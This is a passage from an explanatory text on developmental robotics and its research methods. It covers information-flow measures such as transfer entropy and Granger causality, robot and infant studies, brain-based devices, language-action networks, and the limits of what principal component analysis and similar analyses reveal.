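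The robot played a ball game with an experimenter and had to change its behavior when the experimenter did. Both alterations made it inflexible. A robot that expected too much variance ignored its errors and carried on as before. One that expected too little overreacted, so its intention fluctuated and then became stuck. Idei and colleagues compare this inflexibility to the resistance to change that is common in autism.

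The experiment shows that either alteration is enough to make this robot inflexible, but it can't show that either one causes inflexibility in autistic people. Opposite faults produced similar behaviour, which is a good reason not to infer the cause from the behaviour. A slow motor or too little training might also make a robot inflexible. The researchers altered the expected variance because an existing theory of autism implicates it, so the robot's behaviour shows that the theory is workable rather than that it is correct.

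Autism also begins early in life, whereas this robot had learned its task before the researchers altered it. In a later study, *Homogeneous Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability Induces Overfitting to Sensory Noise* (2020), Idei and colleagues made the network's units unusually alike in how easily they become active, and then let the robot learn. No one could ethically run the equivalent experiment on a child. The robot came to expect too little variance, though no one had set that directly, and it was inflexible, clumsy and poor at generalising. These problems all developed through learning from the single change to the units.

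The 2018 experiment leads to a prediction that researchers can test in people. The two kinds of inflexible robot behave alike, but their networks respond very differently to a surprise, with almost no weighted error in one and far too much in the other. Idei and colleagues suggest that brain recordings and patients' own accounts of their experience might distinguish the same two groups among people. If autistic people who strongly resist change showed normal responses to surprise, that would count against this explanation of their inflexibility.

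## How is the flow of information between motors and senses measured?

Turning the head shifts almost everything a person sees but barely changes what they hear. A regular relation like this between an agent's movements and the resulting changes in sensation is called a sensorimotor contingency. In an influential 2001 article, the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed that such relations are the raw material of perception, cognition and eventually consciousness. Some contingencies depend on the sense organ, like the effect of turning the head, and others depend on the object, like the way a sponge gives way when squeezed but a cup doesn't.

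Hoffmann and Pfeifer find the idea powerful but too loosely stated to put into equations or program into a robot. In 2013 Thomas Buhrmann, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Xabier Barandiaran made it more exact. They described an agent and its surroundings as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how each quantity changes from moment to moment. They then distinguished four things that people might mean by a sensorimotor contingency:

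| Term | Meaning | Example: a hand squeezing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor environment | How sensations depend on movements, whatever the controller does | The pressure on the fingertips for every possible squeeze |
| Sensorimotor habitat | The courses of movement and sensation that this agent's own controller produces | The squeezes this hand makes, including how it adjusts as the pressure rises |
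| Sensorimotor coordination | The patterns that help with a task | Squeezing in a way that distinguishes a sponge from a cup |
| Sensorimotor strategy | Patterns of coordination, taking into account their value to the agent | Squeezing gently, because a hard squeeze might break the cup |

An experimenter can study the sensorimotor environment by sending the motors random commands, which don't depend on any controller. Studying the other three requires letting the agent control itself.

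Buhrmann and his coauthors wrote equations for very simple simulated agents. Such equations are hard to write for a real robot with springs, slipping feet and a dozen sensors, but its builders can record every command and sensor reading and look for relations in the recordings. Hoffmann and Pfeifer used information theory for this because it has so far worked better than dynamical systems theory on real systems with many variables.

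### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a signal's value is:

entropy = −(p₁ × log₂ p₁ + p₂ × log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the probability of one possible value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because guessing "heads" is usually right. A sensor with 16 equally likely values has 4 bits, and a sensor stuck at one value has 0.

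Information in this sense does not measure meaning or usefulness. A robot watching television static, for example, receives many bits but learns nothing from them.

Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures how much one signal's present helps to predict another signal's future beyond what the second signal's own past predicts. For a motor and a sensor, looking back only one step, it is

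T(motor → sensor) = sum of p(s′, s, m) × log₂ [p(s′ | s, m) ÷ p(s′ | s)]

Here m is the present motor command, s is the present sensor reading and s′ is the next reading. The sum runs over every combination of the three. p(s′ | s) is the probability of the next reading given only the present one, and p(s′ | s, m) is its probability given the command as well. If the command doesn't help predict the next reading, the two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

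The formula has to include the sensor's own past because most readings change slowly. A knee bent at 30 degrees now will still be at about 30 degrees a hundredth of a second later. Without that correction, anything that happens to match the knee's present angle would seem to predict its future angle.

Suppose a robot chooses each motor command by tossing a fair coin, and a touch sensor copies the command one step later. The sensor's present reading, s, doesn't help predict its next reading, s′, so p(s′ | s) is 0.5. The present command, m, determines the next reading, so p(s′ | s, m) is 1. The flow from motor to sensor is therefore log₂(1 ÷ 0.5), or 1 bit. The flow from sensor to motor is zero, because no sensor reading helps predict the next toss.

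If the sensor copies the command wrongly 10% of the time, the flow becomes

0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.53 bits

A 10% error rate thus removes almost half the flow. The missing 0.47 bits are the entropy of the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, because someone who knows the command still can't be sure whether the sensor copied it correctly.

### A flow without a cause

Now suppose that the motor has no effect on the sensor. A bystander tosses a coin, and whenever it lands heads, she signals to the robot, which issues its command one step later, and she taps the touch sensor herself two steps after the toss. The sensor again matches the previous motor command every time, and the transfer entropy from motor to sensor is again 1 bit. No analysis of these two signals could show that the motor doesn't drive the sensor, because the recordings look just like those from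 a robot whose motor does.

An experimenter can find the mistake by ignoring the bystander's signals and flipping a separate coin to choose the motor commands. If the motor drives the sensor, the flow remains 1 bit. If the bystander drives the sensor, it keeps following her coin and the flow drops to zero.

Transfer entropy can also miss a real cause. If a motor alternates between on and off and the sensor copies it perfectly, the sensor's present reading is enough to predict the next one. Knowing the motor's command doesn't improve the prediction, so the measured flow is zero even though the motor controls the sensor completely. Sending the motor random commands exposes this error too.

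Grey Walter made a similar point about his creature with two brain cells. Intervening is easy with a robot because its builders can replace any command with a random one as often as they like, which nobody can do with an infant.

*Turn-Taking Mechanisms in Imitative Interaction*, a 2023 study of two interacting robots, presents transfer entropy as a way to determine whether one robot causes the other's behaviour. But if two robots have learned the same sequence of movements and one runs slightly ahead, the transfer entropy between them could be positive even if neither could sense the other. Cutting the connection between the robots and measuring again would be a simple check.

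### A robot dog on plastic, Styrofoam and rubber

In *Bootstrapping Perception using Information Theory*, Schmidt, Hoffmann and colleagues (2013) applied transfer entropy to Puppy, a four-legged robot at the University of Zurich. Each leg has a motor at the hip and a springy knee without one. Sensors measure the angles of all eight joints and the pressure on each foot. Together with the four motor commands, that makes 16 signals, and the researchers calculated all 240 possible flows from one signal to another.

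They first sent the motors random commands. The strongest flows ran from each motor to the angle of its own hip, as expected, since the motor turns that joint directly. Weaker flows ran from each motor to the knee and foot of the same leg. The calculation thus recovered much of the body's layout from the signals alone. *From locomotion to cognition*, Hoffmann's overview of the project, calls the result a primitive representation of the robot's body, learned with minimal prior knowledge.

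Information also flowed from the hind legs to the front knees, presumably because a push from behind puts weight on the front legs. An anatomical drawing wouldn't show this link, but a robot has to account for it to predict what its movements will do.

Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani had already mapped a body this way, using a robot that started with no information about what its sensors measured or what its motors did. It moved at random, built a map of its sensors and then used the map to learn the effects of its actions. Such maps need a measure of the distance between sensors. One that Schatz and Oudeyer mention adds the uncertainty that remains about each sensor when the other is known. The distance is zero for two sensors that always agree and 2 bits for two unrelated coin tosses. Neighbouring patches of skin tend to register the same events, so they are close together on the map.

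Schmidt and colleagues then had Puppy run with gaits that an earlier study had optimised for speed or turning. The flows were larger than with random commands, and each gait had its own pattern of flows. In a left turn, for example, the right hind leg did most of the pushing, and the largest flows involved that leg, especially its knee. Hoffmann and Pfeifer take the larger flows as a sign of how much structure the controller adds to what the robot senses.

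That may be right, but it doesn't follow that the motors had more influence on the sensors. All four legs share the rhythm of a gait, and a shared rhythm can mislead in the same way as the bystander with her coin. Suppose a knee's angle cycles through the values 0, 1, 2, 1, while the motor of another leg goes through the same cycle one step ahead. The knee is at 1 half the time, and from there it may go to either 0 or 2. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, which the other leg's command removes, so the transfer entropy is 0.5 bits even if that motor has no effect on the knee. It would fall to zero if the formula used the knee's last two angles instead of one, because they show whether the knee is bending or straightening. Independent random commands avoid the problem, so the map of Puppy's body is better evidence about causes than the maps of its gaits.

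Finally, the researchers ran Puppy with one of the same gaits on Styrofoam and rubber instead of slippery plastic foil. The flows to the left foot disappeared because the robot's posture had changed and the foot met the ground at a different angle. The left hind leg pushed off more strongly against the rougher surfaces and its knee bent more, so the flows to that knee became the largest. But the overall pattern stayed similar, and Hoffmann and Pfeifer conclude that the gait mattered more than the ground.

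However, that ranking depends on the gaits and surfaces compared. Three flat surfaces are a mild test, and deep sand might have changed the information flows more than any gait did.

### Recognising the ground

If the gait strongly affects what Puppy senses, it should be hard for the robot to recognise the ground without taking the gait into account. Some made-up knee angles show why:

| Gait | Knee bend on foil | Knee bend on rubber |
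|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 5° | 10° |
| Vigorous | 10° | 20° |

A bend of 10 degrees could mean either surface. A robot that knows which gait it is using can tell which one it is.

Hoffmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Using Sensorimotor Contingencies for Terrain Discrimination and Adaptive Walking Behavior*, tested this on Puppy. They divided the recordings into two-second stretches and had a program identify the ground from them. In one condition the program received sensor readings from all gaits mixed together. In the others it treated each gait separately and used one, two or three consecutive stretches. The program recognised the ground better when it took the gait into account, and better still with a longer history. A later study by Hoffmann's group also found that recognition from sensor readings alone was significantly worse.

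Both results fit the theory of sensorimotor contingencies, which holds that sensations over a short time mainly reflect the agent's own body and movements, and that the properties of the object stand out only during a longer interaction. The advantage of knowing the gait is good evidence that sensations depend on action. The benefit of a longer history is weaker evidence for the theory, because three stretches contain three times as much data as one, so the program can average out more of the noise. If the order of events matters, as the theory suggests, shuffling the stretches should make recognition worse.

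Some gaits also made the ground easier to recognise than others. In Buhrmann's terms, running with such a gait to identify the ground would be a sensorimotor coordination, like squeezing an object to find out how hard it is. Hoffmann's group later had Puppy choose the best gait for each ground. They also used its joint and foot sensors to estimate the length of its strides, without giving it a model of its legs. This let Puppy track how far it had travelled, even when its feet slipped.

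### Keeping a ball in view

Puppy's gaits were fixed in advance, so its sensors had little effect on what it did next. An infant, by contrast, turns its head to follow a moving toy. In *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, Lungarella and Sporns (2006) measured information flow through both halves of the brain-body-environment loop, from sensors to motors and from motors back to sensors, in Roboto, a small humanoid robot with a camera in its head.

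Roboto held a red ball at the end of its arm. Every ten time steps, or about once a second, the arm jumped to a new random position, and the head turned to bring the ball back to the centre of the picture. For comparison, the researchers had the head replay commands from an earlier session, so that it made the same kinds of movement but not in response to the ball.

When the robot tracked the ball, entropy fell near the centre of the picture. To see why, suppose a pixel's redness has 16 levels. If all 16 are equally common, its entropy is 4 bits. If tracking keeps the pixel at the ball's level half the time, and the other 15 levels are equally common the rest of the time, its entropy is about 3 bits. The effect was much weaker with replayed commands.

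Lungarella and Sporns found that tracking also increased mutual information, the amount that knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another. Pixels near the centre became individually more predictable and more closely related to one another. This combination is better evidence than low entropy alone that tracking gives a learner orderly data. A camera facing a blank wall would have the lowest entropy of all, but its pixels would share no mutual information because nothing varies.

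Transfer entropy showed information flowing in a loop, from the ball's position in the picture to the head motors one step later, and from the head motors back to the picture one step after that. With replayed commands, the flow from picture to motors largely vanished because the head no longer responded to the picture. Some flow from motors to picture remained because any head movement still shifts the view. These results match what the builders knew about the robot's connections, so they are a useful test of both the measure and the robot.

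The researchers then varied how often the ball jumped:

| Time steps between jumps | Peak flow from picture to head motors |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 bits |
| 10 | 0.28 bits |
| 20 | 0.23 bits |
| 50 | 0.12 bits |
| 100 | 0.05 bits |

When the ball stayed still, there was no significant flow, even though the robot and its controller were the same throughout and input from the camera could always turn the head. Transfer entropy therefore measures how much a connection is used, not how strong it is, and use also depends on how much happens. A researcher who found less flow in one infant than in another could not conclude that the first infant's brain was less well connected, because less might have happened during that infant's recording.

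The flows also changed with learning. A four-legged robot called Strider approached coloured blocks and "tasted" them with a virtual sensor. At first red blocks were rewarding, and the flow from the red signals in its camera image to its head motors was strong, reaching 0.45 bits. After the researchers made blue rewarding instead, the flow from red fell and the flow from blue rose as high as 0.41 bits. These figures come from a single representative run, though the flows changed in the direction the learning rule should produce.

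Lungarella and Sporns varied the eye of a third robot, a simulated one called Madame. Placing more light receptors in the centre, as in a human eye, increased the flow of information in both directions between the centre of the image and the wheels. They suggest that the shape of an eye can help it gather information. But Madame behaved much the same with every eye they tried, so the extra flow brought no obvious benefit. The fixed-network experiments on evolved eyes are stronger evidence that an eye's layout can help, because they tested what the robot could do with each layout.

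### Bins, samples and pairs

Each signal in the coin example has only two values, but real readings vary continuously, so researchers usually sort them into bins before estimating the probabilities. Lungarella and Sporns used eight bins for transfer entropy. With one step of history, there are 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, combinations of motor command, present reading and next reading. A run of 1,000 time steps provides, on average, about two observations of each combination.

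With so few observations, chance produces patterns that look like a flow of information. If two unrelated signals are spread evenly over eight bins, simply counting the combinations in 1,000 steps gives an average transfer entropy of about 0.28 bits, nearly as much as the strongest flow in the ball experiment. With four bins, it would be about 0.03 bits. But coarse bins can hide small movements, because a knee that moves by 3 degrees may never leave a bin 10 degrees wide.

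As precautions, Lungarella and Sporns smoothed the estimated probabilities instead of just counting, and compared each flow with a baseline calculated after shifting the two signals seven steps apart. They also report that using anywhere from 4 to 32 bins gave qualitatively the same results. Park and colleagues, who measured flows between a simulated body and the oscillators driving it, used a method that is more accurate with small samples. Any such study should also repeat the calculation on shuffled signals, to find out how much flow it measures when there is none.

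More sensors produce more false flows because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of signals. If 1% of unrelated pairs pass a test by chance, Puppy's 240 possible flows would include two or three false ones. A robot with 4,000 touch sensors would have about 16 million possible flows and about 160,000 false ones.

Examining signals in pairs can also miss a real effect. Suppose a sensor responds when exactly one of two motors is on, and a separate coin toss decides whether each motor is on. The two commands together predict the sensor perfectly, but neither helps to predict it alone, so both flows are zero. Lungarella and Sporns also acknowledge that recordings alone cannot give a full picture of causes, because an unrecorded signal may be driving the others. They recommend interventions, such as their own replayed commands.

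### Recording newborns

Kanazawa, Yamada and colleagues (2022) applied the same approach to real infants in *Open-ended movements structure sensorimotor information in early human development*. They studied 12 newborns less than ten days old and 10 three-month-olds. They attached 51 markers to each infant and filmed a minute of spontaneous movement with 12 infrared cameras. The infants were awake and calm, and had no task.

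Cameras can't record muscle activity or proprioception. The researchers therefore fitted the movements to a computer model of an infant's skeleton and muscles, adjusted to each infant's size and weight. From the movements, the model estimated how active each of 144 muscles must have been. It also estimated what each muscle's stretch sensors would have registered, using

proprioceptive signal = 2 × stretch ± 4.3 × (size of the change in stretch)^0.6

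with a plus sign when the muscle lengthens and a minus sign when it shortens. That gave 288 signals for each infant.

They measured the flows with Granger causality, an older relative of transfer entropy. This method predicts a signal from its own past, then adds the past of another signal and measures how much the errors shrink. If the error variance halves, the Granger causality is ln 2, or 0.69. For signals with bell-shaped distributions, that equals a transfer entropy of half a bit. The method needs less data than counting combinations, but the usual version detects only linear relations.

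The researchers calculated the flows in overlapping ten-second windows and kept those stronger than 99% of the flows in artificial signals with the same frequencies. With 288 signals there are 82,656 possible flows, so about 830, or 1%, would pass this threshold by chance. On average, between 6% and 8% passed in both age groups.

A statistical program then sorted the signals into 22 groups by their flows. The groups followed the layout of the body, with muscles around the same joints grouped together, and flows were much more common within a limb than between limbs. This resembles what Schmidt and colleagues found in Puppy. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that infants could learn how their bodies are organised from aimless movement alone.

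The two age groups moved their joints at similar speeds, but flows within a limb were less common in the three-month-olds. Between limbs, flows that started from muscle activity had become more common, and flows that started from proprioception had become less common. Kanazawa and colleagues interpret the decrease between limbs as the fading of newborn reflexes, in which a sensation triggers a movement. They think the increase may mean that infants are beginning to predict what their movements will feel like.

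The researchers also identified 12 recurring patterns of flow and found that three-month-olds switched between them about every three seconds, compared with nearly four in newborns. Short sequences of patterns also recurred across different infants more often at three months. The researchers call this "sensorimotor wandering", by analogy with a wandering mind. The timing is only approximate because each pattern comes from a ten-second window, which blends what happened before and after a switch.

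A more basic difficulty is that nobody recorded the infants' muscles or nerves. The model calculated both muscle activity and proprioception from the same filmed movements, so a flow of information from one to the other doesn't necessarily mean that a command produced a sensation. The model also misses some muscle activity. If an infant tenses two opposing muscles equally, for example, the joint stays still and the film shows no movement.

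Kanazawa and colleagues also found that flows that were common in newborns tended to be less common at three months, while rare ones tended to be more common, with a correlation of −0.44. They take this as a sign that infants seek out new sensations. But a correlation between a starting value and the change from it is nearly always negative, because an unusually high value has more room to fall. If r is the correlation between the two groups' flows, and the flows vary equally in both, the expected figure is

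−√((1 − r) ÷ 2)

The researchers found an r of 0.77, which gives −0.34. Most of the correlation therefore needs no explanation in terms of curiosity.

The comparison of individual muscle groups is uncertain too. There were 484 possible flows between the 22 groups, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons because they had too few infants. At the usual 5% threshold, about 24 flows would appear to differ between the ages by chance. The researchers did correct the broader comparisons within and between limbs, so those are more reliable. But the newborns and three-month-olds were different children, and the older ones weighed more than twice as much, so some of the differences may come from physical growth rather than learning.

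A simulated infant could help with both problems. Researchers know its actual motor commands and sensor readings, so they could estimate the flows from its tracked movements alone, as they would with a real infant, and compare the estimates with the true flows. They could then give the same controller a newborn's body and a three-month-old's to find out how much the flows change when only the body grows.

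## What does access to a robot's neural network reveal?

An infant's brain activity is much harder to record than its movements. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of very large numbers of neurons. Magnetic resonance imaging shows more precisely where activity occurs, but it tracks changes in blood oxygen, which take seconds, and it also requires the baby to keep still. Neuroscientists have only recently learned to scan awake babies during a task, according to the *Hippocampus* pages of The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. In animals, researchers can put electrodes into the brain, but Krichmar and Edelman (2005), in *Brain-Based Devices for the Study of Nervous Systems*, put the limit at hundreds of neurons while the animal performs a task. Newer probes can record thousands, which is still a tiny part of a rat's brain.

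A robot's builders can record the activity of every unit in its network and the strength of every connection at every step. They can stop the network, copy it, damage one copy and run both from the same starting state. If the body is simulated and the program reuses the same random numbers, any difference between the two runs must come from the damage. Hoffmann and Pfeifer's third premise, that researchers have easy access to everything inside the robot, is therefore hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much researchers learn from that access.

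### Tracing activity back through a simulated hippocampus

People need the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to form new memories of events, and rats need it to find their way around. It contains place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Gerald Edelman's group at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego built Darwin X, a wheeled robot with a controller modelled on the hippocampus and surrounding areas.

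*Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes the task given to the robot Darwin X, a dry version of a standard test in which a rat swims in milky water until it finds a hidden platform. Darwin X searched an enclosure of about 4.9 by 4.3 metres with strips of coloured paper on the walls. A circle of black paper on the black floor served as the platform. The robot's camera could not detect it, but an infrared sensor could once the robot was on top of it. The sensor's signal strengthened recently active connections, and bumping into a wall weakened them.

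The group trained nine "subjects", which shared one physical robot and one overall brain layout but started with different random connections. Each made 16 attempts. Edelman reports that the median search took 532 seconds in the first four and 224 in the last four. When the researchers removed the platform, a trained Darwin X concentrated its search where the platform had been, as trained rats do.

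The network had 90,000 units and 1.4 million connections. Each unit stood for about 100 neurons, so even a complete recording contains nothing about single neurons. The computer saved the activity of all the units about five times a second, or roughly 100 million readings for one 224-second search. Nobody can read through that many, so the group needed a way to pick out the readings that mattered.

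Their method, which Krichmar and Edelman (2008), in *Design Principles and Constraints Underlying the Construction of Brain-Based Devices*, call a backtrace, starts from one unit at one moment and looks for the units that made it active. In this network, the basic input that one unit gives another is

input = strength of the connection × activity of the sending unit

Suppose a place unit receives a connection of strength 0.5 from unit A, whose activity is 0.8, and one of strength 0.9 from unit B, whose activity is 0.1. A contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and B only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, although B would look more important on a wiring diagram because its connection is stronger. The researchers then look for what made A active one step earlier, and continue back towards the senses. This method requires the strength of every connection and the activity of every unit, which no one can get from a living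 animal.

*Characterizing functional hippocampal pathways in a brain-based device* (Krichmar, Nitz and colleagues, 2005) used backtraces to compare two routes into the hippocampus. Signals from the neighbouring cortex can take the perforant path, which leads directly to each part of the hippocampus, or the trisynaptic circuit, which passes through the parts one after another. More place units depended on the perforant path, and these were crucial for the robot's behaviour, while the units that depended on the trisynaptic circuit responded more selectively to location. The backtraces also suggested that the trisynaptic circuit had more influence in unfamiliar surroundings.

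The builders had put both routes into the network, so the analysis could only show how much the robot used each one. The importance of the direct route also agrees with a 2002 experiment on rats, but that experiment came first, so the robot's result was not a prediction. The result about unfamiliar surroundings is more useful because researchers could test it by blocking the longer route in rats and comparing familiar mazes with new ones.

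The backtraces also revealed variation that would be very hard to find in an animal. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* reports that a place unit might respond in the same way each time the robot passed through a spot in the same direction, but that the activity leading up to the response differed dramatically from one trial to the next. Edelman calls this degeneracy, meaning that different structures can produce the same output, and suggests that it may be common in animal brains too. If so, an experimenter who traces the cause of a neuron's firing once can't assume that the same cells will cause it the next time. But a network with so many overlapping connections was always likely to behave like this, so the finding is more a warning about method than evidence about rats.

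A successor, Darwin XI, allowed a more direct comparison with animals. It ran through a cross-shaped maze, and the researchers examined 2,304 units in one part of the hippocampus across four subjects. Of these, 384 responded to a place only on certain journeys, such as those starting from the east, and 303 responded on any journey. Krichmar and Edelman compare this fairly even split with recordings from rats. Here they used the complete record mainly to calculate a figure that experimenters can also measure in animals.

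### Patterns spread over many units

A backtrace starts from a single unit, but a network may represent something like a verb as a pattern across many units that mean little individually. Researchers often use principal component analysis to look for such patterns.

The method treats each recorded state of the network as a list of numbers, one per unit. It subtracts each unit's average and then forms a weighted sum:

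component = w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + …

The squares of the weights must add up to 1. Within that limit, the program chooses the weights that make the sum vary as much as possible from state to state, which gives the first principal component. The second is the sum that varies most among those at right angles to the first. A made-up network with two units shows why this is useful:

| Command | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | First component | Second component |
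|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch red | 0 | 1 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| Watch blue | 1 | 0 | −2.1 | 0.7 |
| Push red | 3 | 4 | 2.1 | −0.7 |
| Push blue | 4 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The first component separates watching from pushing and accounts for 90% of the variation. It is 0.71 times the sum of the two units after subtracting their averages. The second component, 0.71 times the difference between the units, separates red from blue. Neither unit alone represents a verb or a colour.

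The example also shows how a network could obey a command it has never practised. Going from "watch red" to "watch blue" adds 1 to the first unit and subtracts 1 from the second. Making the same change to the state for "push red" gives the state for "push blue". Linguists call language compositional because the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. A network with this layout has a simple form of this property.

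### A robot arm that learned sentences and movements together

Jun Tani's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology has looked for such layouts in networks that learn language and action together. *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that later appeared in *Science Robotics*, describes a network for a robot arm that grasped, moved and stacked coloured blocks. Five colours and eight actions gave 40 commands, such as "move red left" and "put green on blue".

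The network learned from recordings of the physical arm. Each recording contained camera images and joint angles, and was paired with a sentence. The network had to represent the sentence as a short list of numbers, and training pushed the part that handled vision and movement to produce a matching list. The network therefore had to organise sentences and movements in a common way.

To test the trained network, the researchers gave it a command and had it generate the images and joint angles it expected during the movement. They compared these with recordings of the real movement and did not have the arm perform the generated ones. After training on 32 of the 40 commands, the network did well on the other eight. It still did well after training on 24, but poorly after training on 16. It also did worse when the researchers reduced the number of colours and actions, even if they trained it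 on about the same fraction of the combinations.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues then applied a form of principal component analysis to the short lists. In the networks with 40 or 30 possible commands, the actions were arranged in much the same way for every colour. In the 40-command network, stacking lay on one side, moving on the other and grasping in between. Commands absent from training fell roughly where they would fit the pattern. In the networks with 15 or 9 commands, the arrangement differed from colour to colour. The plots are more convincing because the orderly layout appeared only in the networks that generalised well.

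The researchers conclude that the network grouped the actions by how similar the movements were. That is plausible, but the wording of the commands alone could have produced much of the grouping, since all the moving commands contain "move" and all the stacking commands contain "put" and "on". Training a second network with an unrelated made-up word for each action would show how much of the grouping comes from the movements.

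The researchers also found a division of labour between the network's two image memories that nobody had programmed. When the arm moved a block, the block disappeared from one memory and appeared in the other. The network also had visual attention, which let it focus on part of the picture. When the researchers removed both memories and attention and trained the network again from scratch, its errors on unlearned commands almost quadrupled for images and doubled for joint angles. This shows that the network needed these parts to learn well. Removing them from a trained network would show how it used them after learning.

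### Sixty commands out of 180

The arm had learned from prepared recordings, whereas infants choose many of their own movements. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Theodore Tinker, Kenji Doya and Tani therefore built a simulated robot that explored for itself. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 commands, such as "push left green cone". The robot practised 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 120.

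In each episode, the robot had 30 steps to carry out a command on one of two objects. If it succeeded, it received a reward. Whenever it achieved any goal, including one that nobody had asked for, a "tutor" named what it had done. The robot also received a reward for curiosity. Its network made a guess about the state of the world before each new sensation and revised it afterwards, and the reward was the size of the revision:

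curiosity = sum of (revised probability × log₂(revised probability ÷ earlier probability))

Suppose the network gives two possibilities a 50% chance each, then revises these to 90% and 10% after the new sensation. The revision measures 0.53 bits. (The real network guesses continuous quantities, but the principle is the same.) The robot learned to choose movements that led to large revisions, while the network learned to guess better, which made the revisions smaller. An action therefore stopped being interesting once the robot could predict its results, much as in the Playground experiment.

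After 60,000 rounds of training, curious robots succeeded on 85.1% of the unlearned commands, while robots without curiosity succeeded on 41%. After another 60,000 rounds, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity speeds up this kind of learning but isn't strictly necessary for it.

The word "unlearned" may also need qualification. As the task is described, a robot could achieve a goal outside the 60 by accident and hear the tutor name it. If this happened, some of the 120 commands were new only as commands, since the robot had already achieved those goals and heard their names. The most curious robots also received rewards for surprising words from the tutor, so they had an incentive to seek out such accidents. Repeating the experiment with a tutor that named only the 60 practised goals would show how much this matters.

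Vocabulary made an even bigger difference than curiosity. With the small vocabulary of four verbs, four colours and three shapes, curious robots that practised a third of the commands succeeded on only 29% of the rest. Tani's group suspects that the experience a learner needs grows with the number of words rather than the number of commands those words can form. This would help to explain how children can understand so many sentences they have never heard. But the two vocabularies also differed in how often each word occurred. Each verb appeared in ten practised commands on average in the large vocabulary and only four in the small one. Giving each verb the same number of practised commands in both would separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of practice per verb.

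The robots could carry out the practised commands well before they could handle new ones. To see what had changed in the network, the researchers applied principal component analysis to its states for the commands, averaging over the shapes. By the end of training, the six verbs had the same arrangement for every colour, so verbs and colours varied along different dimensions, as in the two-unit example. Halfway through training, the arrangement was not yet fully consistent across colours, especially for "touch the top", "push left" and "push right". The two pushing actions were also the slowest to develop.

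The recordings were most helpful in explaining the U-shaped learning of exceptions, which nine of the ten robots showed when the researchers swapped the meanings of "watch magenta pillar" and "be near green pole". Success rates alone can't explain the dip in performance, since the robots might have forgotten what they had learned. In the one robot whose states the researchers plotted, the state for "watch magenta pillar" lay among those for the other "watch" commands in the middle of training, as it would if the robot were applying the general rule. By the end, it had moved next to the states for the "be near" commands. This is good evidence of overgeneralisation, the mistake children make when they start saying "goed" after they have said "went". However, final success on the exceptions ranged from 5% to 90%, so a plot of one robot can't show what happened in all ten.

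Another test showed what the robot expected to see. The researchers gave it one real image and then replaced its sensations with its own predictions, so it had to act as if in a dream. Once fully trained, the robot touched the top of a yellow pillar this way. Halfway through training, it had made inaccurate predictions, wandered about and "seen" an object that wasn't there.

### What a crane has in common with a child

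The robot in these experiments resembles a small truck-mounted crane. It has two wheels, an arm with two joints, a 16-by-16-pixel camera, and 16 touch sensors. It is a poor model of a child by Hoffmann and Pfeifer's standard, which is that the robot's shape, senses and actuators should be as human as possible.

It still learned practised commands before new ones, and made the characteristic mistakes with exceptions. So a learner can show these patterns without a human-like body, and can show one of them without any body. In the 1980s, David Rumelhart and James McClelland's network for English past tenses produced a U-shaped curve without senses or limbs. A researcher who wants to know how rules come to interfere with exceptions therefore gains little by giving the learner fingers or artificial muscles.

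But the same fact makes the experiment weaker evidence for embodiment. If networks with very different bodies, or none, make the same mistake, the explanation probably lies in how they learn from examples. The body should have more effect on which actions are learned first. Pushing something sideways is awkward for a crane, but an infant with two hands may find it no harder than pushing it forwards. To test this, researchers could give the same network a different body and compare the order in which it learns the verbs.

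### A chip with nothing hidden

All these analyses found something orderly inside a network. Trying the methods on a machine whose workings are already known helps show whether such findings amount to understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. They used an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors and wiring, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

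Computer science students already learn what a good explanation of the chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two numbers, for example), stores the result and fetches the next one. Engineers can explain the circuit that does the adding as an arrangement of logic gates, and each gate as an arrangement of transistors.

In one analysis, Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. A transistor like that performs a small part of some general operation, such as addition, which one game needed while starting up and the others didn't. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because removing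 it stops only that game.

Next they examined how the activity of individual transistors varied with the brightness of the pixels the chip displayed. A few responded strongly to brightness, as some cells in the visual system do, but none of those they show directly helped set the brightness. They also calculated Granger causality, a measure related to transfer entropy, which researchers have also used on infants' movements and on Darwin X. The analysis correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

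Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, using a method related to principal component analysis. Some components closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for reading from or writing to memory. These signals are real and important, but finding them did not show how the chip computes.

This last result is relevant to Tani's robots. The researchers knew that the commands consisted of verbs, colours and shapes, and they found components that matched. The plots show that the network's states contain this information in an orderly form, but the robot might not use it in that form, just as a transistor can respond to brightness without controlling it. Principal component analysis also finds the largest variations, but a small variation may have more effect on what the robot does.

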